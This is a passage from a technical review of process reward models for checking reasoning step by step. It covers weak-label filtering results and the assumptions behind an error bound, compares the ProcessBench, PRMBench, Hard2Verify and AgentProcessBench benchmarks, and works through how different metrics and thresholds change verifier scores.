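On RPE1, training on all 351,000 solutions gave 64.0%, while training on 100,000 selected ones gave about 64.5%. Half a point is too small to show that selection improved the PRM, but matching the full set with less than a third of the data is useful. It isn't clear that the selection rule produced this result, because Chan and colleagues mention no comparison with 100,000 randomly chosen solutions, which might have done just as well.

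Using several labellers seems to have helped a little more. F1 on RPE1 was 62.0% when all the solutions were used but the labels came from a single judge prompt. The appendix gives 68.5% as the full-set score on RPE1, but its table shows that this is the average over all four cell lines.

The PRM helped less on the new cell line, RPE1. Compared with taking the generator's single most likely answer, selecting with the PRM gained 10.8 points on RPE1, versus 15.3 on HepG2, 15.4 on Jurkat and 12.2 on K562.

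Changing the generator as well reversed the small advantage of the selected data. On RPE1, with solutions from the biology model rbio1, the PRM trained on the full set reached 70.6%, while those trained on the selected sets reached 68.4% (CellProfiler) and 69.7% (ESM). On whether a gene changes, all three scored between 78.8% and 78.9%, close to the 79.2% that a perfect choice among the eight solutions would give. The gap therefore comes from the direction questions, on which the PRM trained on the full set scored 62.3% and the other two scored 58.0% (CellProfiler) and 60.7% (ESM).

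The selected data again gave higher accuracy on a different task. The KEGG task, named after a database of biological pathways, asks which disease follows from a change in DNA. Accuracy was 83.4% with the full set, 84.5% with CellProfiler selection and 84.1% with ESM selection. Chan and colleagues interpret this as a "less-is-more" effect, in which noisy labels make the PRM learn patterns specific to the original task. But the task had 290 questions, so the gain was three questions with CellProfiler selection and two with ESM selection.

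Their explanation also fits poorly with their results for separate groups. If disputed labels harmed transfer, P1 alone should do well on KEGG and P4 alone badly. With the ESM version, P4 alone did better, scoring 85.2% against 79.0% for P1 alone, a difference of 18 questions. With the CellProfiler version, P1 alone did better, as expected, by 82.4% to 80.3%. Adding P4 to P1 improved accuracy in both versions, to 86.2% with ESM and 85.5% with CellProfiler. Chan and colleagues suggest that some steps in P4 are hard rather than wrong, in which case dropping every disputed step would lose them.

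All of these results are based on final answers, and no expert labelled any steps. This is a serious limit on PerturbQA, where each question has only two possible answers and a solution with invented biology can easily reach the right one. A PRM could improve every score above by learning to recognise likely answers while making little use of the reasoning. There is some reason to suspect this, because the judges were given the correct answer while labelling and were prompted to assess whether each step moved towards it. The rollout labels also depend on the answer. When Chan and colleagues replaced the 32B judge with a 4B one, the average F1 hardly changed (68.5% and 68.6%), as one might expect if much of the information in the labels comes from the known answer.

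The same point affects the claim that the PRM surpassed its teacher, Qwen3-32B. Average F1 was 68.5% when the PRM chose among the eight solutions and 50.7% when Qwen3-32B did. But Qwen3-32B had the answer when it labelled the steps and presumably didn't when it chose between solutions, so the PRM learned from labels made with more information than Qwen3-32B had in this comparison.

### What the error bound assumes

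Chan and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how often the PRM misjudges a step. Its logic is easier to see from some simple accounting. Let α be the share of weak labels that are wrong, d the share of steps on which the PRM disagrees with the weak label, and g the share on which the weak label is wrong and the PRM is right. Then

$$\text{true error} = d + \alpha - 2g.$$

Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. A PRM that copies them has d = 0 and g = 0, so its error is 20%. A PRM that corrects three quarters of the wrong labels and copies everything else has d = 0.15 and g = 0.15, so its error is 5%. The theorem's assumptions guarantee that g is large enough, by letting good labels correct bad ones nearby. In words, they are:

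- The reliability assigned to each step equals the real chance that its majority label is right.
- Steps close to a step on which the PRM is stable have the same true label as that step. (Stable means that the PRM gives nearly all of the step's neighbours the same verdict.)
- The PRM is stable on most steps, and it doesn't disagree with the weak labels too often.
- Any sizeable set of stable, well-labelled steps has enough badly labelled steps among its neighbours for the correction to reach them.

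The printed proof needs slightly more than the last of these, because it counts only badly labelled neighbours that the PRM gives the same verdict.

More fundamentally, the bound covers only one distribution. It relates the PRM's error on a population of steps to the quality of the weak labels on that same population. It has no term for the distance to another population, so even if every assumption held for the three training cell lines, the theorem would not bound the PRM's error on RPE1 or KEGG.

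If the filter is applied separately to the new population, its most fragile assumption seems to be that neighbouring steps share a true label. Suppressing a gene may lower another gene's activity in liver cells but have no effect in retinal cells. Two steps that claim this effect, one for each cell type, will use nearly the same words but have different true labels. The biological version of the neighbourhood search doesn't separate them either, because it represents the two genes but not the cell line. The same problem occurs in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a step wrong while barely altering its vector.

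The link between agreement and reliability is also likely to change under distribution shift. Six labellers who agree may nearly always be right on familiar biology but much less often on an unfamiliar task, and finding this out requires checked labels from the new task. Stability is easier to test because it depends only on the PRM's own verdicts, but even a perfectly stable PRM can be wrong.

### Lost hard cases and shared errors

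Labellers agree most often on easy steps. To see how this affects filtering, suppose two labellers each mislabel a step with probability e, and their errors have correlation ρ. The probability that both are wrong is e² + ρe(1 − e). The table compares an easy step (e = 10%) with a hard one (e = 40%).

| | Easy step | Hard step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels before filtering | 10% | 40% |
| Kept, independent errors | 82% | 52% |
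| Wrong among those kept | 1% | 31% |
| Kept, ρ = 0.21 | 86% | 62% |
| Wrong among those kept | 3% | 34% |

The filter discards more of the hard steps and is less effective at removing label errors among those it keeps. When errors are correlated, more steps survive, which makes the result look better even though the surviving labels are worse. Consensus filtering also requires agreement on a whole solution, so long solutions are probably less likely to survive than short ones.

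The correlation in the table comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), where the errors of ten language-model judges had an average correlation of 0.21. Averaging the verdicts of ten such judges gives about as much information as averaging those of 3.5 independent ones. More accurate judges didn't necessarily make more independent errors, so choosing better judges isn't enough to fix the problem. The judges were choosing the better of two responses, and the correlation for step labels could be higher or lower.

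Some agreement rules exclude hard problems. *ConsensusBench* (2026), which looks for claims that recur across correct solutions, leaves out any problem with fewer than three correct rollouts. Rewarding agreement can also distort the choice of problems. *KnowRL* (2025) had to add a difficulty filter because models rewarded for consensus began to write tasks that were too simple or too complicated.

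It is less certain whether losing hard cases harms the trained model. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sorted training examples by whether a model's repeated predictions agreed. Reinforcement learning on 61 examples with mixed predictions did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset, which supports keeping disputed cases. But removing the examples that the model always got wrong improved performance. Some of those may have been mislabeled or too hard to learn from. The test was small and concerned a different task, but it suggests that a filter should treat disputed cases differently from those the model always gets wrong. Balanced sampling in DC-W2S keeps disputed steps, but it doesn't identify which of them are labeled correctly.

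Errors that all the labellers share are a more definite problem, because no rule based on agreement can find them. Using different labellers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) fine-tuned a model on solutions whose answers matched a consensus. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose by 4.5 points with consensus among different models, 1.5 points with agreement among one model's own samples, and 5.5 points with the true answers. By that standard, six labellers from the Qwen3 family offer little variety. Combining rollouts with a judge offers more, since the two methods fail for different reasons, but some errors still get past both.

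Filtering can leave false positive labels on solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found such solutions most often on Omni-MATH. If 1,000 right-answer solutions from that benchmark include 434 flawed ones, and the Monte Carlo labels mark all 1,000 as flawless, filtering keeps only the solutions that the judge also accepts. A judge that does as well as it did on ProcessBench, where it accepted 90.9% of flawless solutions and located 36.6% of errors, would keep about 514 of the 566 flawless solutions and at most 275 of the flawed ones. Up to 35% of the remaining solutions would then have false positive labels, down from 43%. The same calculation for GSM8K gives at most 2%, down from 5%.

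Consensus filtering would more than halve this kind of error on grade-school problems but might remove less than a fifth of it on olympiad problems. It also discards the solutions in which the judge found the flaw, because the rollout labels didn't match the judge's. The only solutions of this kind left in the training set are those whose bad reasoning is labeled as correct.

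## Which benchmarks test step-level verification?

A PRM may have learned the mistakes that filtering leaves in its weak labels, so testers need labels that human experts have made or checked, preferably on solutions the PRM hasn't seen. The public benchmarks differ in who wrote the solutions, how the errors arose and what counts as an error. How much distribution shift each benchmark represents depends on the PRM's training data, and the comparisons here assume a PRM trained on weakly labelled solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems.

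### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Llama and Qwen families wrote the solutions. The models divided their work into paragraphs very unevenly, so Zheng and colleagues removed the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones, aiming for one complete piece of reasoning per step.

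Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical training then looked for the earliest error in each solution. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing condition or justification. The annotators had reference solutions because even mathematics doctoral students hesitated over the harder problems. Three annotators judged each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. If no three of the five gave the same answer, the solution was dropped. About 30% of the solutions were dropped during annotation, mostly because of such disagreement.

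A model must return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. A PRM instead returns a score for each step, so the tester sets a threshold and takes the first step scoring below it as the PRM's answer.

One item asks for the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The first four steps of the solution, by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, are in essence:

| Step | Content |
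| --- | --- |
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360°. |
| 1 | 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°. |
| 2 | Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). |
| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. |

The label is 2 because the identity in step 2 has the wrong sign. It should be cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The correct answer is 152. Step 3 is true but builds on the error, so it has no label.

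The four parts of the benchmark differ in more than difficulty:

| Part | Flawed | Flawless | Right-answer solutions with an error | Steps per flawed solution | First three experts agreed (flawed) | First three experts agreed (flawless) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 3.5% | 5.3 | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 18.8% | 6.8 | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% | 8.9 | 52.8% | 85.0% |
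| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 51.8% | 8.6 | 47.8% | 80.1% |

For a PRM trained on school and competition mathematics, the GSM8K and MATH parts are a baseline, and the other two are a shift to harder problems. This shift is especially demanding for PRMs trained on weak labels, because Monte Carlo labels usually miss errors in solutions that still reach the right answer. Such solutions make up 259 of the 759 flawed solutions in the Omni-MATH part, compared with 7 of 207 in the GSM8K part.

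But lower scores on the harder parts don't reflect difficulty alone. The solutions there are also longer, so the error can be in more places. The models that generated the solutions differ too, because Zheng and colleagues left the weaker ones out of the two olympiad parts and a bug kept two of the strongest out of the MATH part.

The labels are also less certain for harder problems. Based on the number of annotators each solution needed, an average of 90% of the annotators who judged a flawed GSM8K solution agreed with its final label, compared with 83% for Omni-MATH. Both figures overstate agreement, since every annotator's vote helped decide the label and the most disputed solutions were removed. Even so, a PRM exactly as good as a typical annotator would appear to get worse as the problems got harder.

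ProcessBench involves a much smaller change in generator for many PRMs. Eight of its twelve generators are Qwen models, which wrote about 72% of the solutions in the two olympiad parts. A PRM trained on solutions by Qwen models will already have seen a similar style in training.

Researchers still use the benchmark. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a PRM trained without step labels or known answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also used it, and concluded that step annotations in the training data remain particularly important for doing well on it.

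### PRMBench

ProcessBench shows whether a PRM can find an error but not which kinds of error it misses. Song and colleagues built PRMBench to separate them. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain errors of a specified kind. The benchmark has 6,216 samples with 83,456 step labels, in nine categories:

| Group | Category | What the PRM has to handle | Samples |
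| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Steps that the solution doesn't need | 758 |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step | 758 |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A claim that contradicts established facts | 757 |
| Soundness | Step consistency | Two steps that contradict each other | 758 |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A result that holds elsewhere but not here | 757 |
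| Soundness | Confidence invariance | A false claim made with great confidence | 757 |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or assumption | 756 |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | A true-looking statement with a subtle change | 750 |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | Different correct solutions to one problem | 165 |

The last category contains no errors. Its solutions come from the reasoning model QwQ, and a PRM should accept all of them.

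A model must judge every step, for redundancy as well as correctness, so the simplicity group tests something that most PRMs never learned.

Five volunteers with a bachelor's degree or equivalent checked only 10% of the samples and found the inserted changes correct and reasonable in just over 92% of them. If the rest are similar, up to 500 samples have a doubtful change. Three volunteers also took the test on 450 samples and scored 83.8, where 100 means full agreement with the labels. Some of the gap will be human error, but some of the labels may also be wrong.

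For the PRM assumed here, PRMBench is hardly a shift in subject or difficulty, as PRM800K consists of MATH problems. It does differ in the kind of error and the length of the solutions, which average 13.4 steps against 7.1 in ProcessBench. Song and colleagues also used similar methods to make a science version, PRMBench-STEM, with 1,619 samples in physics, 1,543 in chemistry and 2,342 in biology. Its solutions are shorter, at around seven steps. PRMBench-STEM does test a change of subject, but its errors are also mostly artificial.

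### Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test verifiers on the kind of work that the best models were producing at the time. Its 80 problems come from ten recent sources, including the Putnam competition and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and its shortlists. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem. Removing unsuitable solutions, such as those with a few very long steps, left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total.

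The data company Turing supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator labelled each solution, which took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. The work took more than 500 hours in total. The annotators had the official solutions and could use the internet, mathematical software and language models. Pandit and colleagues describe the reviews as agreement checks but give no agreement rate, so, unlike for ProcessBench, there are no figures showing how contestable the labels are.

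The annotators labelled 58% of the steps as correct. The test can score a model on judging every step, judging whether the whole solution is correct, or, as in ProcessBench, finding the first error.

Annotators mark a step that uses a theorem as wrong unless the theorem's conditions hold and the solution applies it properly. If a solution handles a second case "by a similar argument", they have to check that the argument works for that case.

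In one item, based on problem A1 from the 2024 IMO shortlist, Claude Sonnet 4 had to deal with every real number α that isn't an even integer. It wrote α as a whole number m plus a fraction β and invoked Weyl's equidistribution theorem, which describes how the fractional parts of multiples of a number spread out, but it covered only the case where m is odd and β is at least 2/3. The annotators rejected the step because it ignores even m with β between 0 and 1/3, such as α = 2.1. They also wanted the solution to state which estimate it was taking from the theorem and how it chose one of the quantities involved. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step.

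A verifier has to detect what the proof leaves out, because the proof contains no wrong sum. This takes a different ability from detecting the sign error in the cosine problem.

Hard2Verify is a large shift for a PRM trained on weak labels. The problems are harder, the generators are stronger and the standard is stricter. Also, 78.5% of the samples are open-ended, with no short final answer to compare with a key. Pandit and colleagues put that share at 10.3% in ProcessBench. Monte Carlo labelling needs a known answer, so a PRM trained only on Monte Carlo labels has probably never seen a proof problem. If it scores lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, the comparison can't show which of these changes caused the drop.

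Hard2Verify is also too small to separate two PRMs with similar scores, though it can show that a PRM fails badly on frontier proofs. The published accuracies on flawless solutions are all consistent with a total of 42 such solutions, so each one changes the accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. The problem is worse for PRMs, because Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the benchmark's 200 solutions to tune each PRM's threshold. The figures for Qwen's two PRMs are consistent with a test on the remaining 100, of which only 18 are flawless, so each flawless solution changes the accuracy by 5.6 points.

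### Tool use and images

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies step-level testing to language models that use tools. Its 200 tasks come from four existing benchmarks and involve searching for information, calling software functions and holding long conversations with users. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to GPT-5, attempted each task, producing 1,000 attempts with 8,509 labelled steps.

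Each step gets a label of +1 if it is correct and makes progress, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but changes little, as when an agent opens a valid web address that returns an error page. Fan and colleagues added the neutral label because an agent often has to explore before it knows what will work. They also point out that a tool-using model may be unable to undo its mistakes, for instance after deleting a file.

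Two annotators labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.767. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 53%. The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced both of them in the same direction. However, the final labels matched each model's only 67–72% of the time, so the annotators didn't just copy them.

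This setting differs in almost every way from the one a mathematics PRM is trained on. A step may be a tool call, its correctness may depend on a policy or on what the tool returned, and the neutral label has no counterpart in a score trained on "correct" and "wrong". Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges, so their results don't show how a mathematics PRM would perform.

VisualProcessBench covers problems that include images. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trained PRMs on VisualPRM400K, a dataset with 16 rollouts per step, and used VisualProcessBench to test how well they detect wrong steps. The dataset and the benchmark come from the same project, so the distribution shift between them may be smaller than it appears. The shift would be much larger for a PRM trained on written mathematics, which could only be tested on this benchmark if its underlying model can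 process images.

### Overlap with training data

PRMBench has the clearest problem with overlap because its original solutions come from both the training and test sets of PRM800K. A PRM trained on PRM800K may therefore have seen the original solution with every step labelled correct. This could help the PRM if the altered steps stand out against the original, or hurt it if the PRM gives a high score to anything that resembles the original.

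Training on PRM800K may have only a small effect on PRMBench scores. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, which by its name trained on this data, scored 52.0, below the 57.7 average for open PRMs. But that is one model, and it may be weak for other reasons. A tester using PRMBench on a PRM trained on PRM800K should first remove every sample whose problem appears in the training data.

When Zheng and colleagues trained their own PRM on PRM800K, they removed the training samples that shared a problem with ProcessBench. Other developers who use PRM800K need to do the same, at least for the MATH part of ProcessBench.

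This doesn't address what the underlying language model learned before PRM training. GSM8K and MATH have been public since 2021, and a model that has memorized the answers can detect that a solution is wrong without locating the error. Hard2Verify is safer because its problems are recent and memorized answers help little in checking a proof. That protection won't last, because its contests run only up to July 2025 and the official solutions are public, so newer models may well have been trained on them.

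### Inserted errors and older generators

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify use errors that a model made while trying to solve the problem. PRMBench inserts errors instead, because that's the only practical way to get about 750 samples of each kind of error. The results can be odd, as one of Song and colleagues' printed examples shows.

The problem is to multiply four terms containing cosines, and the solution correctly reduces the product to sin²(π/8) sin²(3π/8). Step 8 of the altered version proposes using the formula for the sum of two sines, and step 9 gives it. The formula is true but no use for a product, and the benchmark labels step 9 "wrong". Step 14 states that the detour doesn't help, and step 15 gives the correct answer, 1/8. The benchmark labels both steps "wrong". Step 16, which states that "the mistake" didn't change the value, is labeled "correct".

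A PRM that accepts step 9 because the formula is true will lose marks. A PRM could also catch some errors only because the wording signals them, which the wording of a model's real errors doesn't usually do. One example can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to read a sample of the items before relying on a PRMBench score.

First errors also tend to come earlier in ProcessBench than in PRMBench. Most in ProcessBench fall within the first six steps, even on olympiad problems, whereas the average in PRMBench is step 7.8. Song and colleagues found that PRMs such as Math-Shepherd's detected later errors better, so PRMBench may make these PRMs look better than they would on natural errors.

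PRMBench scores also had almost no relation to success in Best-of-8 selection. Across seven PRMs, the rank correlation was −0.05, where 1 would mean the same order on both tests. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that PRMs can choose right answers while missing bad steps. That is plausible, but all seven were within 2.4 points of each other in Best-of-8, so their order there could easily be due to chance, and the result isn't good evidence against either test.

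Benchmarks built from natural errors become outdated. The solutions in ProcessBench come from models released in 2024 or earlier, with at most 72 billion parameters. If newer generators make fewer and subtler mistakes, a PRM could do well on ProcessBench and still miss most errors in use. Pandit and colleagues found some support for this concern when they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and one another's solutions. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at writing solutions. This benchmark is becoming outdated too, because newer models have since replaced all three generators at the frontier.

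### What counts as a wrong step

The benchmarks treat steps after the first error in incompatible ways. In the class average problem, ProcessBench would record the error at step 3 and ignore steps 4 and 5, which build on it. Hard2Verify would mark those two steps wrong as well, because its annotators must reject anything that depends on an earlier error. AgentProcessBench has a similar rule, but it stops applying once the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask.

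An average PRMBench sample has only 2.1 wrong steps, and the first comes a little past the middle of the solution, so roughly four of the later steps must count as correct. This is partly because PRMBench is made by inserting errors into good solutions, so the steps after an error can continue as if it weren't there.

A PRM that gives steps 4 and 5 a score of 0.90 would lose nothing on ProcessBench but would make two mistakes on Hard2Verify's step labels. Both results are fair if the tester knows what the PRM learned. For PRMs whose training data stop at the first error, as Zhang and colleagues' do, the fair comparison is the first-error task, which Hard2Verify also offers. Gadetsky and colleagues define their PRM's training target as the position of the first error and test it on ProcessBench, which matches that target.

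The position of the first error can depend on convention. If a proof overlooks a case, the Hard2Verify annotators mark the final step, since no written step contains the omission. A verifier that flags an error earlier, where the proof divides the problem into cases, has arguably found the same flaw, but it gets no credit for the location.

None of the reference labels measures the chance of success, which many weakly labelled PRMs learned to predict. For example, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* explicitly defines its PRM's score as a probability of success but uses VisualProcessBench to test it on error detection. A PRM can do badly on that benchmark and still predict success well, since the generator may often recover from its errors.

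### Matching the benchmark to the question

No single benchmark isolates every shift, so the choice depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Testing question | Benchmark | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How reliable is the PRM on familiar kinds of problem? | ProcessBench, GSM8K and MATH parts | The problems are old and public, so overlap with training data is likely |
| Does it still find the first error on harder problems? | ProcessBench, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH parts | Solution length, generators and label certainty change along with difficulty |
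| Which kinds of error does it miss? | PRMBench | GPT-4o inserted the errors, and people checked only a tenth of the samples |
| Does it accept different correct solutions? | PRMBench, multi-solution category | It has only 165 samples |
| Can it check proofs by strong models? | Hard2Verify | It has only 200 solutions, of which about 42 are flawless |
| Does it transfer to physics, chemistry or biology? | PRMBench-STEM | The errors are mostly artificial |
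| Does it transfer to tool use? | AgentProcessBench | The three-way labels don't correspond to a score for correctness |
| Does it work on problems with images? | VisualProcessBench | It shares its origin with VisualPRM400K, so it may be too close to some PRMs' training data |

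## Which metrics suit step-level verification?

The benchmarks use different metrics, and the choice of metric can decide which of two PRMs looks better. For example, in an invented test set of 100 ten-step solutions, experts found no error in 40. In each of the other 60, step 7 is the first wrong step and steps 8 to 10 build on it. A step counts as flagged if the PRM scores it below a threshold of 0.5.

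| Solutions | Number | What the PRM flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawless | 32 | Nothing |
| Flawless | 8 | One correct step |
| Flawed | 30 | Step 7 only |
| Flawed | 12 | Step 4 only, which is correct |
| Flawed | 6 | Step 9 only |
| Flawed | 12 | Nothing |

Two crude judges serve as baselines. One accepts every step. The other is an answer checker, which compares the final answer with a key and flags step 10 if they differ. Of the 60 flawed solutions, 20 still reach the right answer, so the answer checker flags the other 40.

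### Plain accuracy and its replacements

If every step after an error counts as wrong, as in Hard2Verify, the set has 760 correct steps and 240 wrong ones. The PRM judges 776 of the 1,000 steps correctly, a plain step accuracy of 77.6%, while the judge that accepts everything gets 76.0%. If the test drops the steps after the first error, as ProcessBench does, the PRM gets 93.9% and the judge that accepts everything gets 92.7%. Accepting everything does almost as well as the PRM in both cases because most steps are correct.

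Some real PRMs accept almost every step. Song and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps in PRMBench but flagged only 21.2% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, accepted 82.9% of the correct steps and flagged 58.2% of the wrong ones. About 16% of PRMBench steps are wrong, so plain accuracy would be roughly 84% for ReasonEval-7B, the same as for accepting every step, and 79% for GPT-4o.

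The usual remedy is to measure accuracy separately on correct and wrong items. Let a₊ be the share of correct items that a verifier accepts and a₋ the share of wrong items that it catches. Pandit and colleagues combine them in two ways:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{a_+ + a_-}{2}, \qquad \text{balanced F1} = \frac{2\,a_+ a_-}{a_+ + a_-}.$$

The PRM accepts 740 of 760 correct steps (a₊ = 97.4%) and rejects 36 of 240 incorrect steps (a₋ = 15.0%). Its balanced accuracy is 56.2% and its balanced F1 is 26.0%. Accepting every step would give 50% and 0%, respectively.

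ProcessBench F1 is balanced F1 computed over whole solutions. Here, a₊ is the share of flawless solutions in which the verifier reports no error, and a₋ is the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step. The PRM's a₊ is 32/40 and its a₋ is 30/60, so its ProcessBench F1 is 61.5%.

The harmonic mean matters most when a verifier is very one-sided. On Hard2Verify's first-error task, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on balanced accuracy, 49.4% to 41.8%. On balanced F1, which uses the harmonic mean, Llama scored only 2.5% and Qwen scored 37.3%. Llama's two scores imply that it was right on about 98% of one kind of solution and 1% of the other, which fits a model that almost never reports an error.

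A PRM's balanced F1 should be reported with its accuracies on error-free and erroneous solutions, because PRMs with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of mistakes. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 47.9 for Math-Shepherd's PRM and 47.3 for EurusPRM-Stage2. Math-Shepherd's PRM accepted 91.7% of the error-free solutions and located 32.4% of the errors, while EurusPRM-Stage2 accepted 44.0% and located 51.2%. A user who wants few false alarms would therefore prefer Math-Shepherd's PRM, and one who wants to catch more errors would prefer EurusPRM-Stage2.

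### PRMBench's combined score

PRMBench uses ordinary F1 scores, which depend on precision as well as recall. Let TP be the number of correct steps accepted, TN wrong steps flagged, FP wrong steps accepted and FN correct steps flagged. Then

$$F1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}, \qquad F1_{\text{neg}} = \frac{2TN}{2TN+FP+FN},$$

$$\text{PRMScore} = w_1 F1_{\text{neg}} + w_2 F1.$$

In the invented set, ordinary F1 is 86.9% and negative F1 is 24.3%. Weighting them equally would give a combined score of 55.6%. A verifier that accepts every step would still score 43.2%, because its ordinary F1 is 86.4% and its negative F1 is zero.

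Song and colleagues chose the weights in their score to separate the tested models as much as possible. This is useful for a leaderboard, but it makes the score hard to interpret, and models that perform very differently can still get similar scores. ReasonEval-7B and ReasonEval-34B scored 60.0 and 60.5, yet the smaller model flagged 21.2% of wrong steps and the larger one 48.4%. The larger model also accepted fewer correct steps (79.1% against 95.5%). Balanced F1, calculated from those accuracies, would be about 35 for the smaller model and 60 for the larger.

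Another drawback of ordinary F1 under distribution shift is that it changes with the share of flawed items. Suppose a PRM flags 80% of flawed solutions and 20% of flawless ones on every test. Its F1 for detecting flawed solutions would be 81% in the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, where 52% of solutions are flawed, and 86% in the Omni-MATH part, where 76% are. The PRM would seem to do better on the harder problems, even though its behavior was the same. Balanced F1 would be 80% on both.

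### Finding the first error or judging every step

The table gives all the scores for the invented set. In the row for whole solutions, a verifier rejects a solution if it flags any step, and it gets credit even if it flags the wrong step.

| Metric | PRM | Accepts everything | Answer checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain accuracy, every step | 77.6% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Balanced accuracy, every step | 56.2% | 50.0% | 58.3% |
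| Balanced F1, every step | 26.0% | 0% | 28.6% |
| PRMBench formula, equal weights | 55.6% | 43.2% | 58.5% |
| Balanced F1, whole solutions | 80.0% | 0% | 80.0% |
| ProcessBench F1 | 61.5% | 0% | 0% |

The answer checker does not evaluate the reasoning, yet it beats the PRM on all four measures that count every step and ties with it on whole solutions. This failure shows only in the first-error score, because the checker always flags step 10 and the error is at step 7.

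The PRM does badly on every-step scoring because it accepts most of steps 8 to 10. If the test counted steps only up to the first error, the PRM's balanced F1 would rise from 26.0% to 66.1%. On Hard2Verify, UniversalPRM-7B had a higher balanced F1 than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B on every step (60.3% against 35.5%), but scored lower on finding the first error (26.0% against 37.3%). Something similar may explain this reversal, since the Qwen model's training data stop at the first error, which puts it at a disadvantage when every step counts.

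First-error scoring avoids that problem, but it ignores every step after the first error, so it can't show whether a verifier recognises a second, independent mistake. It also gives no credit for near misses: if the first error is in step 7, a PRM that flags step 8 scores the same as one that flags nothing.

Step accuracy is also a poor indicator of how often a PRM accepts a whole solution. The PRM in the example accepts 392 of the 400 steps in the flawless solutions, or 98%, but it rejects 20% of those solutions because each of its eight false alarms falls in a different one.

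### Thresholds and shifts in score level

All the scores above depend on the threshold. Suppose the PRM moves to new problems on which each score r rises halfway towards 1:

$$r' = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

The order of the scores stays the same, but every score is now above 0.5. With the old threshold, the PRM flags nothing and its ProcessBench F1 is zero. A tester who tries many thresholds on the new test set and reports the best one will find 0.75, and F1 will return to exactly 61.5%. The report would show no loss, although anyone using the PRM with its original threshold would catch no errors.

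Tuning the threshold on part of the new data and testing on the rest is fairer, because the tester doesn't pick the threshold using the solutions used for testing. But it still hides a shift in the level of the PRM's scores. It measures how well a PRM performs after someone has collected expert labels for the new problems and adjusted the threshold. A user without such labels needs the result with the old threshold, and the gap between the two results shows how much of the loss retuning can recover.

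In PRMBench, Song and colleagues list Skywork-PRM-7B with a combined score of 65.1 in their main results but 36.2 in a separate table, where it accepts only 30.1% of correct steps. A stricter threshold in the separate table could produce this gap, although other explanations are possible.

One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to turn the scores into probabilities for each possible position of the first error. In the formula that Gadetsky and colleagues use for training, the probability that step j is the first error is

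$$p(j) = (1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t,$$

and the probability of no error is the product of all the scores. In the class average problem, where the scores were 0.98, 0.97, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.90, step 3 gets 86% and "no error" gets 8%, so choosing the most likely position gives the right answer. But this rule also depends on the level of the scores. If they all move halfway towards 1, step 3 gets 44% and "no error" gets 48%, and the error goes unreported.

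The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does ignore the level. The ROC curve plots the share of correct items accepted against the share of wrong items accepted as the threshold varies. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(r_{\text{correct}} > r_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(r_{\text{correct}} = r_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where the two scores belong to a randomly chosen correct item and a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1. The items can be steps or, with an aggregation rule, whole solutions. Suppose the lowest step scores in the 100 solutions are as follows:

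| Lowest step score | Flawless solutions | Flawed solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 24 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 30 |

There are 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of a flawless and a flawed solution. Counting each tie as half, the flawless solution has the higher score in 2,072 of them, so the AUC is 0.86. It's still 0.86 after the scores move towards 1.

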